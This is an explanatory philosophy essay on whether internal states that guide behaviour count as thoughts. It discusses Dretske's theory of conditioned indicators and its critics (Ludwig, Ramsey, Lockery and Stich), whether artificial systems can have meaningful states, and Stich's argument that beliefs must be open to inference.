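# Does a Representation That Guides Behaviour Count as a Thought? Functional Role, Inference and Reasons in Animals and Trained Machines

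## What is the difference between having content and being a thought?

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a state is what the state is about, or how it presents the world as being. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining. A map, a fuel gauge and perhaps the firing of a cell in an animal's brain also have content in some sense, though nobody would call them beliefs. Some of these also guide the behaviour of the system they belong to. They are the hard cases, because guiding behaviour according to how things are is a large part of what beliefs do. Philosophers disagree about whether carrying information and guiding behaviour is enough to make an internal state a thought, and those who think it isn't disagree about what else is needed.

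"Thought" here includes beliefs, desires and similar states, as well as the sentences that run through someone's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes, for example, that people believe they have heads but hardly ever reflect on it.

Four cases help explain the difference between having content and being a thought. The first is a thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit that turns on the boiler.

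A toad snaps at small moving things. In experiments where pieces of black card move past at constant speed, toads turn and snap at a strip that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but respond very little when the same strip moves broadside. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain fire in a strong burst just before it turns towards the worm-like strip, but only weakly when the strip moves broadside.

A rat sits in a box with a bar and a light. Pressing the bar brings food only while the light is on. After some training, the rat presses the bar when the light comes on and mostly leaves it alone otherwise.

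Finally, a woman gets up from the sofa and goes to the fridge because she wants a drink and believes there is one there.

In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) compared a rat like this one with a man going to the kitchen for a drink, and concluded that the rat's state is a poor model of the man's belief.

### Content, error and role

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The second half of this definition matters most. The curve of the thermostat's strip correlates reliably with the temperature of the room, which makes it an *indicator* of that temperature. But a state cannot indicate something that isn't so, which means correlation alone doesn't allow for error. Many theorists therefore add function: a representation is a state that is supposed to indicate something, because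 an engineer installed it for that purpose, or because evolution or learning favoured it for doing so. If someone holds a lighter under the strip in a cold room, it bends as it would in a warm one, and so fails at its function of indicating the room's temperature.

Such failures are called *misrepresentation*, and whether one has occurred depends on the content of the state. Suppose the toad snaps at the card. Its state is false if the firing of its midbrain cells has the content that food is there, but if the content is only that something small is moving lengthwise, the state is true and the toad has had bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the corresponding choice for frogs. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the content depends on what the signal must match for the frog's prey-catching to succeed in the usual way, so the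 content is that frog food is present, not that a small dark thing is moving.

The same encyclopedia entry separates the question of what makes a state have any content at all from the question of what gives it one content instead of another. Answering both leaves open whether the toad's state is a thought. Someone could decide that the state's content is *food there* and still wonder whether the toad believes that there is food there.

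Believing is a *propositional attitude*, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The woman believes that there is a drink in the fridge. Her guest may doubt it or hope for it, which are different attitudes to the same proposition. On one very common view, these attitudes differ in their *functional role*, the pattern of causes and effects that a state has among inputs, other states and behaviour. Seeing a bottle on the shelf an hour ago caused the woman's belief. The belief leads her to go to the fridge when she is thirsty, and it would make her surprised to find the shelf empty.

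*Inference* is forming a belief from other beliefs that support it. If the woman believes that either the bottle is still in the fridge or her brother has drunk it, and then learns that her brother has been away all week, she will conclude that it is still there. A *belief-desire explanation* accounts for an action by citing what the agent wanted and how she thought she could get it. Both the belief and the desire are necessary. Lockery and Stich point out that if their man had believed there was nothing to drink in the kitchen, he would have stayed where he was or looked elsewhere. If he had believed there was a drink there but had not been thirsty, he would have stayed in his chair.

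### Two claims about role

Philosophers use functional role in two different ways that are easy to confuse. One is in conceptual role semantics, which *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) defines as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The view works well for the word "and". Someone who infers "p and q" from p together with q, and infers p from "p and q", seems to have grasped the word's whole meaning.

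The other view, functionalism about attitudes, is that a contentful state's role makes it a belief rather than a desire or some other kind of state. Block notes that a person can accept that role distinguishes believing from desiring without accepting that it also distinguishes believing that snow melts from believing that grass grows.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that the woman's drink is water, and that she has a duplicate on a planet otherwise exactly like Earth. In this version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, the liquid in the duplicate's fridge superficially resembles water but has a different chemistry. The two women's states play the same inner roles and both are beliefs, yet on Putnam's view one is about water and the other is about the other liquid. Defenders of conceptual role semantics have replies, such as adding an external factor to meaning or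 counting relations to the outside world as part of a state's role, but these replies concern what the women believe, not whether they believe it.

The same content can also play different roles. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, observe that anyone who can believe something can also deny it, hope for it or desire it. They explain this by separating the representation from the thinker's relation to it. In an older picture, the mind puts copies of one inner sentence into a "belief box" or a "desire box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike this picture because it suggests that all beliefs lie in a single store, but they keep its distinction between representation and relation.

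Whether a state that guides behaviour is a thought is a question for functionalism about attitudes, and it arises whether the state's content comes from evolutionary history, learning, role or some mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief considers a division of this kind, in which causal role settles whether a state is a representation but not fully what it represents, and remarks that this seems to abandon full-blown functionalism. That objection looks minor here, because we can hold that beliefs differ from desires in what they do without a functionalist theory of everything mental.

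It is harder to say which role matters. The same entry reports that philosophers often endorse functionalism about belief without even sketching the role, and it lists four causal relations that many take to be typical. First, attending to something in good conditions causes the belief that it is as it appears. Second, reflecting on premises causes belief in what plainly follows from them. Third, believing that an action would bring about a desired outcome causes an intention to act, if there is no stronger desire against that outcome. Fourth, a belief leads to an assertion when circumstances favour sincerity. The woman's state has all four, while the toad's has something like the first, since looking at the strip brings it about, and nothing like the last. Functionalists also weight these relations differently. Brian Loar, who worked out the roles in unusual detail, emphasised perception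 and action over inference and assertion.

### Five demands on a thought

The possible answers form a rough ladder. To count as a thought, a state might have to meet only the first of these demands, or several, or all:

1. It has content.
2. It controls behaviour because of that content.
3. It combines with desires, so that what it leads to depends on what the agent wants.
4. It combines with other beliefs in inference.
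5. It figures in explanations by reasons.

The order of these demands is partly a convenience, since one can imagine a pure intellect that meets the demand for inference but has no desires.

The thermostat has content only because an engineer gave its strip the function of indicating temperature. Lockery and Stich grant that the engineer wired the strip to the switch because the strip indicates temperature, so what it indicates helps explain why the device works as it does. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals, which are thoughts of the kind that needed explaining.

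A state can also have content and cause behaviour without causing it *because of* that content. A heavy dictionary can hold a door open whatever is printed in it. Butlin (2022) makes the same distinction in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, saying that a thought might cause behaviour without its content being relevant. The rat's inner response to the light is a fairly good example of a state that causes behaviour because of its content. It came to produce pressing during training because it went with the light, and pressing was rewarded only when the light was on. Fred Dretske built a theory of belief on such learned connections.

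The connection between the toad's midbrain cells and its snapping presumably exists because snapping at such shapes fed its ancestors. If that evolutionary history is enough, the toad's signal controls behaviour because of its content. If the toad must have learned the connection itself, an untrained toad's signal doesn't meet the requirement. A trained toad's signal may, because toads that regularly take mealworms from an experimenter's hand come to treat large moving things, including the hand, as prey. One defence of the learning requirement is that without it plants and simple artefacts would count as agents. Butlin calls this defence simple but unsatisfying. It shows what follows from dropping the requirement, but gives no independent reason why learning should matter.

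Combining with desires is a bigger step. The woman's belief is not tied to any one movement. If she wanted to keep the drink from her guest, the same belief would lead her to go to the fridge and hide the bottle, and if she wanted nothing, it would not lead her to act. Hunger does affect the toad, whose prey-sensitive cells respond very weakly when it is well fed. But as far as this evidence shows, hunger only strengthens or weakens one response, without putting the information that prey is present to a new use.

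Not everyone thinks so much is necessary, even for wanting and believing. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system is a believer if one can reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want. He applies this strategy to people, chess computers and clams. He writes that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature". McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, also allowed thermostats beliefs, though he wanted such ascriptions made conservatively.

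Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts much of Dennett's approach but denies that a thermostat has thoughts. He argues that it is legitimate to attribute wants and thoughts only where doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover all the facts, so "it wants food" explains nothing further. It would explain something if the creature got food in many ways in many settings, and the only description that fitted every setting was that it resembled ones in which the creature could do something to get food. (Bennett says "resembled" to allow for the creature's mistakes.) The idea of getting food would then pick out a pattern that no list of triggers captured.

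This view seems better because it explains why attributing beliefs to people is more than a convenience, while attributing them to a thermostat adds nothing to the wiring diagram. It also makes having beliefs a matter of degree. The thermostat doesn't qualify at all. The toad qualifies slightly, since it can turn, approach, snap, or walk round a fence to reach prey, although a fairly simple visual formula describes much of what triggers its behaviour. Watching the rat press settles very little. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the light now triggers pressing whether or not it wants the food. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by making the food unwanted and seeing whether the rat stops pressing.

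The woman's belief clearly meets the demand for inference, as the reasoning about her brother showed. The rat's training requires only a link from light to bar, which the rat could have without being able to draw any conclusion from the light's being on. Some of the woman's own states may not meet the demand. Early stages of vision carry information that helps to produce her beliefs but isn't available to her general reasoning, and Stephen Stich called such states *subdoxastic*. The ladder therefore classifies states rather than creatures, since a person with one state that meets every demand can have many others that meet far fewer.

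Explanation by reasons is the hardest demand to pin down, because "reason" is ambiguous. When we say the reason the boiler came on is that the strip bent, "reason" just means "cause". When we say the woman's reason for going to the fridge was that there was a drink in it, we show why going there made sense from her point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* lists rationalizing, alongside explaining and predicting, among the things people do with beliefs and desires. Perhaps any state that combines with desires and enters into inference already supplies reasons, so this demand adds nothing. Or perhaps an agent must also be able to treat a consideration as counting in favour of an action, in which case a rat that pressed a lever because it wanted food and expected to get it might still have no reasons of its own.

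The differences between the steps are real, even if Dretske was right that it is a matter of terminology how rich a creature's representations must be to count as beliefs. They matter for explaining behaviour, because a rat that presses because it wants food should stop when the food loses its appeal, whereas a rat driven by a trigger should carry on. They also matter for deciding what can be harmed. Some argue that frustrating a being's desires can wrong it, and for anyone who accepts this, it matters a great deal whether an animal or a machine wants the outcome it works towards or merely responds to a signal.

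## Can a learned signal guide behaviour because of what it means?

A rat that presses a bar when a light comes on has an inner state that carries information about the light. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show that the meaning of such a state, and not just the state itself, helps explain what the animal does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his later remark that we can reject "at the outset" any theory that says meaning makes no causal difference.

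When a man walks to the kitchen for a beer, nerve impulses contract his muscles. A complete neuroscientific account of those impulses would apparently explain every movement without mentioning what he believed, so it is hard to see how the meaning of his beliefs could affect what he does. Dretske replied that this account explains only one of the two things that need explaining.

### Triggering and structuring causes

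Dretske begins by separating behaviour from bodily movement. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything. When the rat lifts its own paw, something inside the rat causes the movement. Dretske therefore takes behaviour to be the whole process of an internal state *C* causing a movement *M*, with the movement as its last stage. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, rejects the theory but agrees that this distinction matters. The question "Why did I move my arm?" seems to be about something more than "Why did my arm move?", which is about an event. On Dretske's view, the first question is about why *C* caused *M*.

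We can explain why *C* causes *M* in two ways. Lockery and Stich give the example of a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer, because the warmth trips a thermostat that switches on the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the *triggering cause*, because it set the process off. A visitor who knew this would probably still want to know why anyone had connected the thermostat to the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps the friend did it as a joke. Whatever led to the wiring is the *structuring cause* of the door's opening.

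Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is, in one sense, an early trigger, since the friend's work with the wires triggered the connection between the thermostat and the motor. That work is a structuring cause *of the door's opening* because it produced the standing condition without which warmth would never have opened the door.

Dretske's boldest claim is that when we ask for an agent's reasons, we are always asking for a structuring cause. For example, a duke stands up because the queen enters the room. Her entrance triggers his standing by causing him to believe that she has come in. On Dretske's view, when we ask for the duke's reasons, we are asking why that belief makes him stand rather than having some other effect or none.

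### How an indicator becomes a belief

What an internal state indicates can be part of a structuring cause. The thermostat is an example, but its explanation depends on an engineer who knew what the strip indicated. Dretske needed a case without an engineer and found one in learning by reward, which psychologists call operant conditioning.

He starts with indication. On Ludwig's account, *C* indicates *F* only if the probability of *F*, given *C* and certain fixed background conditions, is one, so a reliable correlation isn't enough. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year and, if the tree stood in dry country, that a lot of rain fell that year. So one state can indicate many things, whether or not anyone interprets it.

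At the start of training, the light produces a state *C* in the rat's visual system, and *C* indicates that the light is on. Other states of the rat indicate other things, such as the hum of a fan. None of these states makes the rat press the bar, but as it moves about it eventually does so by chance. A press brings food only when the light is on, and the food strengthens the connection between *C* and the movement the rat has just made, *M*. The state that indicates the hum occurs as often with unrewarded presses as with rewarded ones, so it gains no special control over pressing. After enough trials, *C* causes *M*.

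*C* causes pressing, when so many other states of the rat don't, partly because *C* indicates the light. If the food had depended on a tone, the state that indicated the tone would have come to cause pressing instead. In Dretske's terms, reward *recruits* *C* as a cause of *M* because of what *C* indicates, and *C* thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. *C* now represents the light as being on, so it can be wrong. If an experimenter produced *C* in the dark by stimulating the trained rat's visual system, the rat would press, and *C* would misrepresent the light as being on.

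Butlin sets out the conditions formally. With the letters used here, they are:

1. *C* is a type of internal state that correlates with *F*, a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce *M* when it is in *C*.
3. It learns this partly because *C* correlates with *F*.

A particular instance of *M* is then an action if *C* causes it by the route that the learning established. The third condition makes this a theory about meaning. If a drug strengthened connections in the rat's brain at random, and *C* happened to cause *M* as a result, the rat might press in response to the light as reliably as any trained rat, but what *C* indicated would not explain why *C* caused *M*.

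Dretske counts a state that meets these conditions as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". He takes from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that a belief is an inner map that we steer by, and the trained rat steers by *C*. He thinks human beliefs differ from such states mainly because they belong to much richer networks. Lockery and Stich argue, however, that conditioned states are too coarse to be good models of human beliefs.

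An innate reflex fails the test even if it carries the same information. The toad's midbrain cells satisfy the first condition, but an untrained toad did not learn to snap when they fire. Its genes built the connection, and would have done so even if the toad had hatched in a laboratory where everything that looked like a worm was a piece of card. Dretske makes a similar point about the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this in order to attract pollinators. According to *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007), Dretske rejects the phrase "in order to" because the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted any pollinators.

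### The part that desire plays

Food can recruit *C* only in an animal that finds food rewarding, and Dretske uses this fact to fit desire into the theory. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a pure desire for a result *R* with the system's tendency to link an indicator to a movement when making that movement in the indicator's presence leads to *R*. A rat that desires food is thus one that forms such links when its movements lead to food. The object of the desire is then also part of the structuring explanation. The rat presses when the light is on because *C* indicated the light and because pressing brought food.

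Desire also matters once the connection exists. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a passage in which the job of a belief is to indicate conditions that will lead to *M* "if the right motivational state is present". The trained rat sees the bar but doesn't press it unless it is hungry. Dretske compares the rat to a thermostat, whose strip registers the room's temperature but turns on the furnace only when the room is colder than the setting.

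The comparison understates the theory a little, because the rat's liking for food helped connect *C* to pressing, whereas the thermostat's setting played no part in connecting the strip to the furnace. Still, it suggests how little Dretske needs from a desire at the moment of action. This account of the training would remain true even if hunger only switched a trained response on and off.

### What the neurobiology of conditioning shows

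Dretske described learning schematically, using letters for states and arrows for causes. Lockery and Stich asked whether anything in nervous systems corresponds to the letters. Dretske's theory requires identifiable indicators, sites that produce particular movements, and a way of connecting the indicators to those sites that depends on what the indicators indicate.

The first two were easy to find. Work on touch by Vernon Mountcastle and on vision by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that states of the nervous system vary with stimuli in the environment. Physiologists had known since Charles Sherrington that stimulating the right region of the brain or spinal cord can be enough to produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink.

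The third was more difficult, because in 1989 neurobiologists knew very little about how operant conditioning works. Lockery and Stich therefore turned to classical conditioning, in which the reinforcer follows a stimulus no matter what the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after a bell. They argued that the difference doesn't affect the structuring explanation. In both kinds of conditioning, many indicators could gain control of a movement, and the one that does indicates the stimulus correlated with reinforcement.

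Their main evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Siphon sensory neurons connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal than a touch to the siphon. In the experiments they describe, researchers paired activity in one siphon sensory neuron with tail shocks. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger gill response, while another siphon neuron whose activity had not been paired with shock did not. Later work located the change at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

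This fits Dretske's scheme well. Each sensory neuron indicates touch to one region of the siphon, and training strengthens the link from the neuron whose activity predicted the shock. The thermostat example suggests that learning creates a new connection, but in *Aplysia* it strengthens an existing one. Lockery and Stich think this difference is harmless, because the theory requires only that what an indicator indicates should help explain why it gained control and the others didn't.

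They seem right about that, but the result is good evidence that learning selects indicators by what they indicate, and weaker evidence that the resulting behaviour is action. In the classical experiments the slug never learns that withdrawing its gill achieves anything, and the shock produces that movement anyway. The result also commits Dretske to saying that sea slugs have proto-beliefs, which he accepted. Those who find this absurd may conclude that his conditions are too easy to meet. Butlin reaches the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that some trained image classifiers meet them.

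### Is a reliable indicator only a relay?

One could describe the slug's sensory neuron as a link in a causal chain from touch to muscle without mentioning representation. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), argued that this is the better description of such states. On his view, they reliably relay signals but do not represent anything. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* cites Ramsey for the general point that representations should be more than "causal mediators" that happen to carry information. Anyone who believes in representations has to say when the information a state carries helps explain behaviour and when it does not.

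Dretske answers the general point by saying that the information in the rat helps to explain why the relay is there. Lockery and Stich illustrate this with identical twin rats, one of which presses a lever when a light goes on while the other does not. A complete map of each rat's circuits would show how the first one presses, but not why the circuits differ. To explain the difference, we need to know that the light was correlated with food in the first rat's past, and that something in its brain was correlated with the light.

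But this doesn't quite meet Ramsey's objection. The tension in a bicycle's brake cable correlates almost perfectly with the rider's squeeze on the lever, and the manufacturer put the cable there for exactly that reason. Yet nobody thinks the cable represents the squeeze, because its job is to pass on a pull. If being chosen for a correlation isn't enough to make the cable a representation, it is hard to see why it should be enough for *C*. A defender could reply that when *C* occurs in the dark it misrepresents the light, whereas a cable that has rusted tight is just jammed. I suspect, though, that this reply sounds right because most of us already think of rats as having a point of view.

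So Ramsey's objection seems to succeed against the claim that recruitment alone turns an indicator into a representation. It is much weaker against Dretske's claim that information helps to explain behaviour, but that claim needs some qualification. The rat's connection grew stronger through a series of particular occasions when *C* occurred, the light was on and food followed a press. The rat would have learned the same thing if *C* and the light had coincided by luck on just those occasions. The reliable correlation that Dretske calls indication explains the learning only indirectly, by explaining why there were so many such occasions.

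### Past wiring and present movement

Some critics object that Dretske has explained only the rat's learning last month, while the physical properties of *C* explain why it presses the bar today. His reply depends on treating behaviour as the process of *C*'s causing *M*. On that view, today's pressing is a case of that process, so whatever explains why *C* causes *M* also explains today's pressing. Similarly, if the friend wired the garage door so that the dog could get out, that explains why the door opens on warm days, even if the wiring is ten years old.

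Ludwig thinks this makes reasons depend too much on the past. When we ask why someone opened a window, we don't seem to be asking about a distant learning period. If you became convinced that a person, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, Ludwig says you would still comfortably explain that person's actions by citing reasons. Yet on Dretske's theory, a person with no history of learning has no reasons. Dretske could accept that and say we are comfortable only because of habits we formed by explaining people with ordinary pasts. His reply would be consistent, but few people will find it easy to believe that they themselves would have no reasons in that situation.

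Ludwig's deeper objection is about timing. On Dretske's account, *C* is a representation because it has the function of indicating the light, and it gets that function when reward recruits it as a cause of pressing. By then it already causes pressing, so the function comes too late to explain why it does. *C* came to cause pressing because it *indicated* the light during training, which is not enough to make it a representation.

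Perhaps we mention a belief's content to point to the earlier indication, which did the causing. Ludwig finds it mysterious why, in that case, we talk about content at all instead of just mentioning the past information. He also substitutes Dretske's definition of representation into the explanation, so that "*C* causes *M* because *C* represents *F*" becomes roughly "*C* causes *M* because *C* causes some movement because it indicated *F*". This leaves out which movement *C* came to cause, and it uses one explanation as the explanation of another. Ludwig argues that Dretske can avoid the problem only by giving content to everything.

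Dretske has a partial defence, because recruitment continues over time. A rat that keeps getting food keeps its connection because *C* keeps indicating the light, and by then *C* has its function. But the connection still persists because *C* indicates the light, not because *C* has that function. Ludwig appears to be right that Dretske delivered something slightly different from what he promised. He promised that the *content* of a belief would explain behaviour, but his account explains it by the information from which the content came.

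Paul Noordhof criticised Dretske's theory and proposed that content explains behaviour because it depends partly on a system's intrinsic properties. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted one of the defects Noordhof had found and said he had known about it when he wrote the book, but he denied that Noordhof's proposal was any better.

### Movements that no one trained

A belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. Ludwig gives the example of someone who believes you have insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing. If he is hot-tempered, he may insult you back, hit you, or plot to embarrass you in public. The objection is that these are different kinds of behaviour, not just different ways to perform the same action, such as tying a shoe. The list has no end, and which behaviour occurs depends on what else he believes and wants. If training connected *C* to *M*, and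 one day *C* causes something else, the training doesn't seem to explain the new behaviour.

Andrew Melnyk similarly objected that Dretske's account cannot extend to novel behaviour. Dretske replied in 1996 that he had not extended it but that it could be extended, and that this was the subject of chapter 6 of *Explaining Behavior*, which deals with how reasons interact.

The account might be extended to cover new behaviour. Suppose the rat has learned to press the bar when the light is on, and has separately learned to climb a ladder to reach a shelf. Someone then moves the bar to the shelf. If the light comes on and the rat climbs up and presses the bar, it has done something that no one rewarded before. *C* keeps its content from the first training and now combines with other states to produce a new sequence. On this proposal, a state gets its content through training on one movement and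 can then contribute to others.

Ludwig considers a version of this and doubts that it is coherent. Reward would have to recruit *C* to cause whatever behaviour suits its content, given the animal's other beliefs and desires, instead of a particular movement. But a reinforcer acts on the animal through stimuli at its surface, and it counts as a reinforcer regardless of which distant state of affairs *C* indicates. It is puzzling how it could fit *C* for a role that depends on that state. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related problem. The steps in a longer sequence of behaviour often fit together because each contributes to a goal, and it is unclear how Dretske's theory accounts for that, even if it can explain single pieces of behaviour.

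Ludwig's doubt is strongest against the simple model in which each reward strengthens one link. A brain might instead contain general machinery for combining its states, and learning might tune all of it. Dretske's theory doesn't rule this out, but the machinery would then explain most of the climb to the shelf, and the recruiting of *C* would explain only where one ingredient came from. The theory is most convincing for the case it started with, in which a rat repeats what it did before. Dretske later argued that even such behaviour can have a "minimal rationality".

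### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

Evolution gave toads their connection partly because of what the midbrain cells indicated. This looks very similar to what happened in the rat, but over a longer time. In *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, Dennett (1991) therefore asked why learning should be the only process that can set up the right relation between an environment, an internal state and behaviour. Evolution and design also seem able to do this.

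Dretske has a good answer about design in an essay quoted in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*. He says that to understand thought we need a recipe for making it out of parts that aren't already thoughts. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't explain what candy is. A thermostat doesn't help either, because its ingredients include an engineer's thoughts.

This answer doesn't exclude evolution, which involves no beliefs or purposes. To exclude it, Dretske relies on a point about what natural selection explains. Suppose a choir admits only people who can sing in tune. The auditions explain why everyone in the choir sings in tune, but they don't explain why Maria does. That may be because she had lessons. In the same way, selection explains why the toads that exist are ones with the right wiring, but a particular toad's genes and growth explain why it is wired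 that way. Learning is different because it changes an individual, so what *C* indicated to this rat explains why this rat now presses.

The choir comparison is imperfect because auditions don't produce singers, while selection over many generations helps determine which combinations of genes come into existence at all. The success of its ancestors' snapping seems to be part of the reason this toad inherited genes for snapping at worm-like things.

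The learning requirement also seems odd when applied to *Aplysia*. Before training, a touch to the siphon already makes the slug withdraw its gill by innate reflex. After training, the same neuron drives the same movement more strongly. Dretske apparently has to say that the weak withdrawal was a reflex and the strong one an action governed by a proto-belief, although they differ only in the strength of a synapse and how it acquired that strength.

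Butlin suggests a further defence of the learning requirement, borrowed from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Agents should be autonomous, meaning that they should have some independence from the information that went into their initial form, such as what their designers knew. This seems to identify something valuable about learning, since an animal that learns can do the right thing in circumstances its ancestors never met. But autonomy reads more naturally as a condition on being an agent than on having meaningful states. Butlin grants the learning requirement for the sake of argument and says that its full justification needs more work.

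The dispute may also be narrower than it looks. Bauer notes that Dretske elsewhere accepts natural functions when explaining what makes it a state's function to represent something. Dretske could therefore allow that the toad's cells represent food and deny only that the toad snaps for a purpose. A line Bauer quotes, "The thinking must explain the doing," states what purposeful action requires beyond a thinker who also acts.

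### Can intelligence be artificial?

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) argued that it cannot. According to Butlin's summary, he reasoned that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. If engineers install the connections that make a machine respond suitably to its surroundings, what the machine's states indicate may explain what the engineers did, but the machine did not acquire those connections through its own interactions with the world.

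This is a different objection from John Searle's. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. *Robot Intentionality III* describes Dretske as granting this but denying that underived meaning, meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, is rare or special. He thought a compass from a hardware store has some. On his view, a machine can easily have states that are about things, but if someone built in its responses, it doesn't behave as it does because of what those states are about.

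The weak step in Dretske's argument is the claim that artificial systems can't learn, since people can build a machine and then let it learn. Butlin finds the claim surprising because Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple connected units. The argument works better if "artificial" describes the intelligence and not the machine. The claim is then that no one can install intelligence ready-made, though a manufactured system might still be able to acquire it.

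*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published with the article, questions even this. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a representational state and a state becoming representational. Dretske needs only the second, since what matters is how a state came to mean something, not how it got into the system. An engineer could therefore build a machine with states that have no meaning of the relevant kind at first, but that will predictably acquire particular meanings, and guide behaviour because of them, once the machine starts interacting with its environment. The reply describes this as a tempered version of the classical dream of artificial intelligence.

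Engineers could build a robot with a light detector weakly connected to its arm, and design it so that recharging its battery strengthens whatever connection was just active. Suppose they know it will work in a room where pushing a lever recharges the battery only when a lamp is on. Within a day, the detector's state would control the arm because it indicates that the lamp is on, and all three of Dretske's conditions would hold. The engineers would have foreseen all of this, including what the state would come to mean. If they had instead set the connection at full strength, so that recharging only kept it from fading, the robot would have behaved the same way from the first minute. Dretske would then have to decide whether keeping a connection because of what a state indicates is as good as acquiring it for that reason.

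## Must a thought be able to take part in inference?

On Dretske's theory, a trained rat's response to a light can be a simple kind of belief even if all it ever does is make the rat press a bar. Suppose the light comes on only when the door of the rat's box is shut, and the rat has learned this too. Dretske's conditions hold whether or not the rat can conclude from the light that the door is shut. Many philosophers think this ability to reach further conclusions separates a belief from a mere signal.

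Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) gives the best-known argument for a view of this kind. His examples all come from people, so we can compare a belief with another state in the same person that carries the same information.

### Information that nobody believes

Bela Julesz showed people pairs of random black and white dot patterns, one to each eye. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. The only clue to depth was binocular disparity, the difference between the positions of the dots in the two eyes, so something in the visual system must register it. But people who saw the section floating could not say why they believed it was in front, except that it looked that way.

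In experiments, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched one, but generally couldn't point to any difference between the photographs.

Stich's other example is grammar. After seeing a few sentences labelled "grammatical" and a few "ungrammatical", people can classify new sentences very consistently without being able to explain how. They presumably rely on stored information about the grammar of their language.

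All three cases involve subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but we are reluctant to call beliefs themselves. Stich attributed this reluctance to two ways in which these states differ from beliefs, their conscious access and their inferential integration.

People usually have access to their beliefs. If we ask a normal, cooperative adult whether something she believes is true, she will generally say that it is. If she is paralysed or would rather keep quiet, she will still usually be aware of the answer. Nobody has this kind of access to binocular disparity. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, because some mechanism is supposed to block access that the person would otherwise have. He thinks we would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness.

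The photographs are a harder case, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. That makes their state look like an ordinary belief that hasn't come to mind. Stich replies that asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she already had, whereas asking the men about the pupils would lead them to form a new one. He uses inference to explain why this description seems right.

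He says beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose that *p* is a rule of English grammar and *q* is the claim that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Ana, a linguistics student, reads an article that convinces her that if *p*, then *q*. Her own language system stores *p* and uses it whenever she hears a sentence. Both premises of a simple argument for *q* are now in her head, but she doesn't conclude *q*. If we ask her whether Chomsky is mistaken, she will say she doesn't know, because she doesn't know whether *p* is true.

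The next day she reads *p* in a textbook, believes it, and immediately concludes *q*. Her language system already had this information, but the textbook gave it to her in a form that could combine with her belief about what follows from *p*. She would have inferred *q* just as easily if the textbook had been wrong about *p*.

Isolation also works in the other direction. A state in Ana's visual system might represent that a certain dot falls five seconds of arc closer to the nose in her left eye than in her right. She could come to *believe* this by hearing it from a scientist, reading it off an instrument, or inferring it from almost any other belief together with a suitable "if... then" belief. But probably none of her beliefs could produce the visual state by inference, and that state leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other features of what she sees.

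Stich admits that the grammar example depends on an assumption he doubts, that speakers store separate rules that could also be the contents of beliefs. If they store grammar in some other form, the example no longer has the same *p* as the content of both a belief and a stored rule. The disparity example doesn't have this problem, since it is easy to say what the state represents.

### Does inference reach below belief?

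Gilbert Harman, in *Thought* (1973), defended a view that would eliminate Stich's distinction. He noted that we judge distance by cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. It is natural to say that we infer where things are from these cues, just as we say that computers infer things. How things look is partly a result of this process, so the process cannot start from beliefs about how things look. Harman traced it back to the stimulation of the retina. Since the perceiver uses these stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", he thought there was some reason to call them beliefs too.

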